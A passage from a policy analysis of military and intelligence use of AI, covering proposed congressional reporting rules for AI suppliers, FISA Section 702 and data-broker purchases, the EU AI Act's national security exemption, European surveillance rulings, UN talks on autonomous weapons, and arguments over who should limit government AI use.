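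Section 1634 of the Senate committee's bill closely resembles this proposal. It would give the secretary seven days to send a company's notification to the armed services committees, with an account of the possible harm. A contractor using another company's model would have to get the required information from that company.

Another section would bar the Pentagon from signing or renewing an AI contract until the supplier had submitted an inventory of its system, covering models, training data, classifiers and safety filters. The supplier would have to be able to provide an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

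These measures would give Congress and the Pentagon much better information about the models, but little about what the government does with them. If the Pentagon used a model to profile residents and the model worked perfectly, the supplier would have no theft, flaw or strange behavior to report. Section 1634 mentions suspected "misuse", but it mainly addresses espionage and sabotage, and a supplier that cannot see the government's prompts would not know about misuse by officials. Even if it knew, its report would reach Congress through the secretary.

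The reporting rules could still ease one part of the dispute with Anthropic. Michael feared that the company might secretly alter a future model, and regular disclosures about access and security would address that fear with far less damage than a blacklist. A supplier excluded in the future could cite the rules as a less intrusive measure that the secretary should have considered first.

The filter inventory could help a supplier such as OpenAI show that the Pentagon knew about its filters when it signed the contract. But it would also give the Pentagon a list of everything that might block a lawful task, and the Pentagon could demand changes before renewing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that demand harder to resist, because being open about a restriction did not protect Anthropic.

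### Speed and enforcement

Critics of legislation can point out that Congress is slow. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's list of prohibited AI uses with one signature on June 5. The Senate committee approved its rules five days later, and six months after that they were still not law. The regulations under section 1653 would take up to another 180 days, until mid-2027, and AI companies will have released several more models by then.

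The delay is a weaker objection to an annual act than to most laws, because Congress can correct a mistake the following year. The executive branch can be slow too, and Hegseth's update of Directive 3000.09 appears to be overdue. A ban on AI nuclear launch decisions does not become outdated when a better model comes out, but detailed testing rules might, so Congress would do better to leave those rules to the department.

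Enforcement is the more serious problem. Under section 1647, Pentagon officials would classify the weapons, approve them, test them, collect the incident reports and write the annual report to Congress. The testing office is meant to be an internal check, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The section does not create an outside inspector or expressly give people harmed by a violation the right to sue.

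Congress could fix much of this. The same bill would give the GAO access to the analyses, recommendations and dissenting views behind troop changes in Europe. The committee could have given the GAO similar access to reviews of autonomous weapons, and withheld money from any weapon that had not passed review. It is hard to see why autonomous weapons should not have a funding condition when troop levels in South Korea do.

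Supporters of legislation can also reasonably reply that a statute does not depend on one company's bargaining power. The Pentagon could escape Anthropic's limits by changing models, but a statutory prohibition would cover every model, including open-weight ones and any that the Pentagon built itself. No supplier could win a contract by offering to ignore the prohibition, and the secretary could not remove it by designating a company a supply-chain risk.

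Each new prohibition would also narrow every existing "any lawful use" contract without a renegotiation.

Anthropic could write its own usage policy, but a senator has to bargain for a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. The crisis exception and the weak surveillance clause may have been concessions to win Republican support. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for using the 2027 act to impose robust limits. The Senate committee's bill would need different wording to do that, at least on surveillance.

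## Courts and watchdogs over domestic surveillance

Congress has put surveillance under outside review before. In the 1970s a Senate committee documented how intelligence agencies had spied on antiwar protesters and other domestic critics. Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, which created a special court and requires the executive to get its approval for much of the spying it does inside the United States. That court has turned down applications and made agencies change their rules. But FISA covers communications that agencies intercept or compel companies to hand over, not data that agencies buy, and the profiling that worried Anthropic can begin with bought data.

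### What needs a court order

The government normally needs a court order that names or describes the target before it can tap a phone or search a home in the United States for foreign intelligence. An official must swear to the facts, and the attorney general must approve the application. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must then find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the line, account or building to be tapped or searched. The judge may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely for speech or protest that the First Amendment protects. The government also needs an individual order to target an American abroad. The hearings are secret, and no lawyer represents the target. Exceptions to the order requirement include emergencies and channels that only foreign governments use.

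In 2025 the court issued 278 such orders covering about 606 targets, 49 of them "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some organizations), according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). In January 2025 the court denied one application because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each facility the government wanted to monitor.

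Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, works on a much larger scale. It lets the agencies target foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad and compel American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over those people's communications, without a separate court order for each person. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

The court approves the program instead of individual targets. Once a year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence submit certifications describing the intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments. They attach rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information collected. The court reviews whether the certifications and rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It also examines reports of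 past violations. Since 2024 it has had to hear from an independent lawyer as well as the government.

The review can force agencies to change their rules. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA did not spell out FISA's stricter standard for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved them seven weeks later. The rewrite was probably a small concession, but the executive waited until a judge was satisfied, which is better evidence that it accepts an outside limit than signing a supplier's contract would be.

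### Searching for Americans in the collected data

When a foreign target emails someone in Chicago, the agencies keep both sides of the exchange. Their analysts can later search the stored messages without a warrant for the Chicagoan's name or email address. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving much else.

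The FBI broke this rule often. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, department reviewers saw a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016, many of them in "batch jobs" that ran a long list of names at once. The surveillance court found fault with the FBI's search procedures in 2018. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

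The FBI tightened its procedures between 2021 and 2023, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now approve a search for an American beforehand, with some exceptions, and the Justice Department audits every such search that the FBI identifies. The law also bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

| Searches for US persons in Section 702 data | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
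|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| FBI searches involving political, media or religious figures and groups | – | 227 | 839 |
| Search terms for message contents (NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center) | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata only, such as who contacted whom | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The FBI's count of searches was 119,383 in 2022, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), so the number had halved before the new law. The Justice Department has found 98.9 percent of the searches it has reviewed since then compliant. The inspector general reviewed only one year and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

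The counts also omit searches made with a filter that one FBI system had included since 2014. The filter let an analyst run a broad search and then pick a single participant's messages from the results. The FBI did not treat this as a new search, so nobody approved, justified or recorded it. Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use was a search. The FBI turned it off and later rebuilt it to log every use, but nobody can reconstruct how often analysts had used it.

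PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the federal privacy board's staff, considers the risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already returned. The Brennan Center responds that without records no one can know what abuses occurred. The staff are right about the data retrieved, but the rules exist to control when an official singles out one American, which officials did when they used the filter.

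The surveillance court seems to have taken the stricter view. In March 2026 it approved another year of collection but objected to similar filters, reportedly used by the NSA and CIA as well as the FBI. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the judge ruled that narrowing a foreign target's results to an American's messages is a search for that American. The agencies would have to rebuild their tools.

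That reasoning should apply to AI. If an analyst loads a foreign target's messages into a model and asks what a named American wrote, the model serves the same function as the filter, and the same approvals and records should apply. It is less clear whether they apply when the analyst names nobody and asks which people in the messages sound sympathetic to a cause. The statute defines a search by the terms used to retrieve data, and this request contains no American's name or number, though the answer might contain dozens.

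### A program running on a secret opinion

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. The law lets existing court approvals stay in effect until they expire, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that companies must still comply in the meantime. They can challenge an instruction before the surveillance court, which can hold them in contempt if they ignore its order. After March, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. The court approved about 600 targets in 2025 and could not handle the program's 350,000, so most of it would end.

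The agencies rely heavily on Section 702. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the NSA. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June urging preparations for the lapse, including, if necessary, a draft executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would replace a limit set by Congress with one that the president could change alone.

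Supporters of FISA Section 702 would rather renew it quickly. Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defense act, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, wanted it renewed before the new Congress arrived because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed the outcome as open.

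Most legislators and the public have had to debate this without seeing the March opinion. Wyden (2026) told fellow senators in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and put the details in a classified letter. The Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders from both parties had asked for publication by May 15. The 180-day legal deadline for reviewing such opinions for release passed on September 13. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then demanded an explanation by November 6, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026). Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the document. The executive still seeks the court's approval each year, but has been much less willing to let the public read the court's criticism.

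### Data the government can buy

Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertisers and data brokers, who resell them. The records usually carry an advertising number instead of a name. Federal agencies are among the buyers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, and the NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic.

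FISA does not stop the government from buying data from brokers, because the sale involves neither wiretapping nor compulsion. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not bar a broker from selling the government similar records obtained from a weather app.

That leaves the Fourth Amendment, which courts held for decades does not protect records people share with a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend this rule to phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The justices ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief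 Justice John Roberts reasoned that the records reveal a person's life in detail, and that people don't really choose to share their movements by carrying a phone.

*Carpenter* concerned records the government had demanded, and government lawyers argue that purchases are different. The Defense Intelligence Agency took the position in 2021 that the decision does not require a warrant for data anyone can buy. On this view, buying a product on the open market is not a search. Privacy advocates reply that months of someone's movements reveal the same things whether the agency pays for them or orders a company to produce them. Their argument fits the Court's reasoning better, at least for long and precise records. But Roberts called the decision narrow and said it did not consider collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, which are the ones an intelligence agency would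 use.

Congress could settle the question. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies from buying from brokers any records they would need a court order to get from a phone or internet company. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. On November 12, 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole and to require a court order for searches of Americans' private messages in Section 702 data. Legislators are far apart on Section 702. Of the two bills the Congressional Research Service describes, one would renew the program unchanged and the other would add a warrant requirement.

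A ban on purchases would address only part of Anthropic's objection. Amodei complained that AI can assemble scattered records, each harmless alone, into a picture of a person's whole life, and do it for everyone at once. Agencies already hold travel, tax and immigration files, and can read public social media posts. Connecting these records used to take analysts so long that agencies could justify it for only a few people. AI removes much of that practical protection without any change in the law. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, cites research from February on using language models to identify anonymous internet users on a large scale. EPIC (2026) says the government wants to use AI on both purchased data and Section 702 data. This is an advocate's claim, but it fits the deal Michael reportedly offered Anthropic in February.

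### The watchdogs

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs from inside the executive branch, with access to classified files. It has five seats and needs three members to act. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. A district judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July 2025.

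Williams was still the board's only member when the staff published its Section 702 report in April 2026. An earlier board had authorized the project in December 2024, but no quorum voted on the result. The staff held briefings with the agencies, got new information declassified and described the FBI's filter in useful detail. Its conclusions were more favorable to the program than the board's had been. In 2023 a majority of the board had recommended requiring court approval of searches for Americans. In 2026 the staff was more worried that paperwork and fear of punishment now discourage FBI staff from making searches they should make. That concern may be fair, but the board had no other members who could write a dissent.

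Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to both Congress and the department's head. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone. The offices still function, and the one at the Justice Department published its review of FBI searches in October 2025. But the dismissals give the remaining inspectors a reason to be careful about which investigations they open.

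### A million phones and a list of protesters

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location records for a million phones in the United States, and an analyst asks a model to list the owners who attended protests.

| Step | Main rule | Who would normally learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the records | No FISA order; Pentagon rules on collecting information about Americans | The broker, contracting staff and agency lawyers |
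| Asking which phones were at protests | Privacy Act limits on records of First Amendment activity | The analyst, anyone who checks the logs, and the supplier if it can see prompts |
| Matching phones to names | The Privacy Act again, and the rules of any other database used | The same people |
| Searching Section 702 data for those names | The search must be likely to find foreign intelligence; a lawyer must approve terms for message contents at the NSA | Justice Department reviewers, and the surveillance court if they find a violation |
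| Tapping someone's phone | Individual order based on probable cause | A judge, beforehand |

No official outside the agency is guaranteed to review what it is doing until the fourth step, when the list of names already exists. Attending a march would not justify either of the last two steps, so the agency might never take them. It could pass the names to another department instead.

The purchase is the first step whose lawfulness is unsettled, because *Carpenter* left the question open. The Pentagon's 2016 manual for its intelligence staff counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect. The manual bars collection solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, but an agency that bought the records to look for foreign spies could say it had another purpose.

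The second uncertainty is whether the analyst's question requires separate legal authority. Government lawyers could argue that studying data the agency already holds is not a new search. The surveillance court's ruling on filters supports the opposite view, but it is based on search rules that Congress wrote for Section 702, and no comparable statute covers purchased records.

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the best legal obstacle to the list. It forbids agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is pertinent to "an authorized law enforcement activity". If some protesters broke windows, the agency might claim that exception. That would be a weak excuse for listing everyone who marched, but the agency's own lawyers would judge it first. The model would also make mistakes, since a phone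 near a march may belong to a reporter or someone who lives nearby.

OpenAI's published amendment appears to prohibit making such a list, and a supplier's safeguards might block the request, but neither would prevent it if the agency ran an open-weight model itself. The oversight board could examine the program only if the program had a connection to terrorism, and the board would need a quorum to act formally. The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate but would first have to hear about the program, most likely from an employee.

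The people on the list would have the most trouble. Prosecutors must notify a defendant when they use evidence from FISA surveillance, but that rule does not cover purchased data. Even someone who found out they were on the list might not get a hearing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown no harm more specific than being discouraged from speaking.

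## Europe's military exemption and its surveillance rulings

Americans who suspect that an agency is monitoring them struggle to get courts to hear their cases, because they usually cannot prove it. Europe's two highest courts have ruled on secret surveillance in cases brought by campaign groups that had no such proof, and several governments had to change their laws. But European governments exempted their armed forces, and largely exempted their security services, from the laws they wrote specifically for AI.

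The Court of Justice interprets the law of the European Union, which has 27 member states. The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 countries, and applies the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Britain left the EU in 2020 but is still a party to the convention.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and sets separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it covers an intelligence service's contractors as well as the service itself.

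The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, excluded only systems with an exclusively military purpose. The member states' governments added national security during the negotiations. France pressed hardest for this, and by December 2022 the governments had written the wider exclusion into their common position. The European Parliament had kept the narrower one. An introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* says that the negotiators disagreed about the Act's scope, among other things, and reached a compromise only in December 2023. The final Act included the national security exclusion that the governments wanted.

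Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives the official reasons for the exemption. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the recital calls international law the more suitable framework for military AI. The treaty argument is about who should write the rules, and each country can still pass a law for its own army.

The recital also covers systems that change purpose. It is not binding in itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

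| Purpose the system was sold for | Actual use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military or national security only | The same | No |
| Military or national security only | Policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily | Yes, and the new user must make the system comply |
| Both military and civilian | Policing or other civilian work | Yes, and the maker must make the system comply |
| Civilian, or both | Military or national security | Not to that use |

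A company that sells the same frontier model to the public and to an army must therefore follow the Act's rules for model makers, though the army's use is exempt. A model built only for security agencies, as Claude Gov was, might fall outside the Act entirely.

A police force that uses a borrowed military system for police work loses the exemption. In a terrorism case, it can be hard to tell whether the work is policing or national security. France's domestic intelligence agency, for example, also has police powers, so the same officers could search the same crowd for either purpose. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal website Verfassungsblog, expects this difficulty to limit the exemption's effect. But it could just as easily widen the exemption's effect, since the agency will usually be the first to decide which purpose applies.

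The Act is much stricter with the police. It bans them from using live face recognition in public places, except to find particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. Even then, the country must first have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The Act imposes none of these conditions on an intelligence service that runs the same software on the same cameras for national security.

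### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention requires parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence".

The AI convention treats national security slightly differently. A country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. This understanding adds little for a country already bound by the 1950 convention, but it prevents the government from citing the AI convention as permission to ignore older duties.

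The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU all signed the convention on the first day, in September 2024. Their signatures are poor evidence that they would accept an outside limit on military AI, since the convention contains none. It also has no court of its own. Instead, its parties are to meet and discuss how well they are carrying it out.

### Phone records and the Court of Justice

Starting in the late 1990s, British ministers used a vaguely worded section of the Telecommunications Act 1984 to order phone companies to give the intelligence services records of everyone's communications. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The government admitted to the practice only in November 2015. Privacy International, a campaign group in London, had already complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears cases against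 the intelligence services. The tribunal then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law applied.

Britain argued that it did not, because the EU treaty makes national security each member state's sole responsibility. France and several other governments supported Britain. They also had a good textual argument, since the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications excludes activities concerning defense and state security.

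The court rejected the argument in October 2020, holding that the exclusion covers what a state does itself. The directive still applies to phone companies when a state orders them to process their customers' data, and it does not allow them to hand over everyone's records indiscriminately.

On the same day, the court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies store such records for possible later use, and here it allowed governments more. A country facing a genuine and serious threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, as long as a court or an independent body can review the order.

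The British tribunal declared the old practice unlawful in July 2021. The ruling changed little, because Parliament had already replaced the 1984 power and Britain had left the EU. Belgium's constitutional court struck down the Belgian law in April 2021. The legislature passed a new one the next year that ties much of the storage to areas with high crime or sensitive sites.

The French government resisted most openly. It asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État refused, but it accepted that the threat to France justified keeping everyone's records. It ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly and to give the independent commission that reviews intelligence requests more than an advisory role. Under a law passed in July 2021, if the prime minister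 overrides the commission's objection, the Conseil d'État must decide within 24 hours, and the surveillance can't begin before then except in emergencies. French governments have since renewed the order to keep records every year, so a power that the Court of Justice allowed for serious threats has become routine. The new review of individual requests is a more substantial concession.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exemption conflicts with these rulings because it covers private companies working for the state, and suggests that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line. But the court avoided the 2002 exclusion by separating the company's activity from the state's, and the governments seem to have learned from that defeat, since the exemption's words "regardless of the type of entity" appear designed to prevent such a separation. The rulings also concern companies that a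 government has compelled to act, whereas a defense ministry that buys a model and runs it on its own servers doesn't compel anyone.

EU data protection law may limit governments more. It also exempts national security, but the same rulings narrow that exemption. Phone locations are personal data, so a private broker in the EU needs a legal basis to sell them, even to an intelligence service. The ministry that wants to profile residents might therefore have trouble buying the records, though the AI Act would not stop it from analyzing them.

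### Bulk interception and the Court of Human Rights

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was intercepting huge volumes of internet traffic from undersea cables. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the practice at the European Court of Human Rights, along with other organizations and journalists.

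In May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber accepted that a government may intercept communications in bulk to look for unknown threats, but required safeguards at every stage, from first authorization to final deletion. It found three faults in the British system. A minister, rather than someone independent of the executive, had authorized the interception. The warrant applications had not described the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. And analysts could search for an identifiable person without first getting specific approval within the agency. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. On the same day, it ruled against Sweden's bulk interception system for different faults.

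Britain told the court that a newer law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, had already tightened the rules. The Act had added judicial approval, but it did not protect journalists enough. Bulk interception continues, but in 2023 the government changed the Act by order so that, except in urgent cases, an independent commissioner must approve any search of intercepted material meant to find a journalist's sources or confidential material.

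### How British judges approve warrants

Before the 2016 Act, a minister alone could sign a warrant to tap a phone. David Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed the system in 2015, recommended that judges issue the warrants. The government instead let ministers keep issuing them but required a judge's approval, an arrangement known as the "double lock". It applies to interception and to hacking by the intelligence services, whether they target one person or collect in bulk.

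The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and the intrusion proportionate to the aim. A judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews that decision. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to reconsider, but cannot issue the warrant if the head commissioner also refuses. In an urgent case, surveillance can begin before the commissioner's review, but a commissioner must decide within three working days.

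Commissioners refuse few applications. Officials may prepare them carefully, or the commissioners may defer to ministers, since they only review the minister's reasons and do not decide the case again themselves. Either way, the executive cannot remove this limit without persuading Parliament to change the Act.

The Act also requires MI5, MI6 and GCHQ to get a warrant, with the same double lock, to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of personal information mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The rule applies even if the agency bought the data, a case that American law leaves open. An agency that wanted a year of location records for a million phones would therefore have to justify the dataset to a judge before using a model to analyse it. The rule does not apply to the Ministry of Defence.

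AI has already added to the pressure to relax this rule. The agencies complained that the warrant process was too slow for widely available data, including data they wanted for training machine-learning models. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter process for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. A commissioner approves a category of such data for a year, and the agency can then add datasets to it without asking again. Phone location histories should not qualify, but large collections of public posts might.

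A judge deciding whether to approve a warrant also has to rely on the facts the agency provides. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had for years broken the rules on storing and deleting people's data, and had failed to tell the officials and judges who approved its warrants. The tribunal declared this unlawful but did not cancel the warrants.

### Why these limits held

The governments did not set up these courts to supervise surveillance. They had joined the EU mostly for other reasons and the human rights convention decades earlier, and ignoring one unwelcome judgment would have put the rest of the arrangement at risk. When France's highest administrative court had to decide whether to defy the Court of Justice, it would not. A new body with power only over military AI would lack this protection, since a government could leave it without losing much.

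The challengers also had standing, meaning the right to bring a case. Since a German case in 1978, the European Court of Human Rights has let people challenge a secret surveillance law in some circumstances without proving that anyone used it against them. The British tribunal can assume that a claimant's allegations are true and decide whether such surveillance would be lawful, so the agency doesn't have to confirm anything. But somebody still has to know that the program exists. Big Brother Watch depended on Snowden's leak, and the full extent of the phone-records program became public only when the government admitted to it.

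The rules were also older than the technology. The right to respect for private life dates from 1950, before undersea internet cables existed, so no intelligence service had reason to ask for an exception for them. By the time governments negotiated the AI Act, their security officials knew how a general rule could restrict them. The Act is also easier to amend than the human rights convention. The EU has already amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies how the Act's rules take effect, whereas a change to the convention normally needs the agreement of all 46 countries.

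The courts mostly obtained better procedures, and Britain and France can still collect or store data about nearly everyone. Both governments accepted an independent check on this power more readily than giving it up.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The AI Act's preamble leaves the use of lethal force to international law, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to add to them, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus.

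UN General Assembly votes are not binding, but they show which states object. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) lists the United States among the supporters, and China, Israel and Iran among those who abstained. In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with seven abstentions, for a text that urged the convention's parties to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". This time the United States and Israel voted against. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other opponents as Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi. China abstained again, as did Poland and Turkey. The 2026 committee vote appears to have been similar, since Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA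 resolution on autonomous weapons* counts one fewer supporter.

European governments are less united on nuclear weapons. At the same session in December 2025, France and Britain joined the United States and Russia in voting against a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9. France and Britain had already declared that humans would keep control of their nuclear weapons, so they seem to have objected to the resolution more than to the principle. Klare (2025) describes the resolution in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* as one of two pioneering efforts to examine the military use of AI.

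In September 2026, nearly 130 countries in the talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding treaty. A review conference in Geneva in November was to decide on the proposal. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

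The opponents gave different reasons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia is partly right, since attacking civilians is a crime whether a person or a machine selects the target. But the existing laws do not specify how well a commander must understand a weapon that selects its own targets, or how much control the commander must have over it. The treaty's supporters want to settle both questions.

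Russia also blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. Deen (2026) quotes this account from Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on November 21, the delegates told an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The instruction omits the word "negotiate", and Rauf says Russia also insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". The countries will decide afterwards whether the result is binding.

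The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any single country can block an agreement under the consensus rule, which also applies to the next two years of work.

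The supporters could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Rauf thinks the countries most committed to binding rules are increasingly willing to do so. The treaty would have stronger wording, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons probably would not join. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither of the earlier treaties. Members can also leave, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat they see from Russia.

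## The arguments over who should decide

No treaty on autonomous weapons is likely soon, so each country has to decide for itself who may limit its government's use of AI. In the United States, many people with no stake in the contract took sides in Anthropic's lawsuits. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists 15 friend-of-the-court briefs filed for Anthropic in late April 2026 and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, Catholic theologians and a teachers' union. The count is a poor guide to opinion on who should decide, because several supporters argued only that the Pentagon may not punish a supplier for refusing. Someone can believe that and still think companies should have no say in how a military uses AI.

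### The case for executive control

The only outside brief supporting the government came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials. AFPI mainly argues that decisions about war should rest with people who answer to voters (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Because the secretary of defense answers to an elected president and the head of an AI company does not, AFPI argues, a company should have no power to decide which lawful military operations go ahead. President Trump put it more bluntly in a post accusing Anthropic of making the Pentagon obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution", which four trade associations quote in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Altman expressed a related view, calling it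 "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power (Fortune, 2026).

AFPI's premises support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. A supplier that won't let its model direct weapons has not decided whether the military will have autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon can buy or build another tool. The supplier comes close to having a veto only when no other tool can do the job. The premise about voters is a reason not to leave the decision to Amodei, but it isn't a reason to leave it to Hegseth alone. It also supports limits set by Congress, since voters can remove its members too.

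AFPI also argues that the military is entitled to treat a supplier as a risk if the supplier can withhold a model, alter it or attach conditions to it. A commander has to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and such a supplier may cause it to fail at that moment, even without meaning harm. The government's lawyers raised a similar concern at a July hearing in California, arguing that guardrails the Pentagon did not know about could endanger troops and civilians. Parloff (2026) followed the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

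Wei and Shu turn this concern into a design principle that they call "decision sovereignty". A state has it if the state controls six things:

- which of a model's outputs may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models and human reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do or passes to a superior
- the logs and other records needed for review
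- final approval of any action

Keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough, in their view, because the supplier may already have determined which options that person sees.

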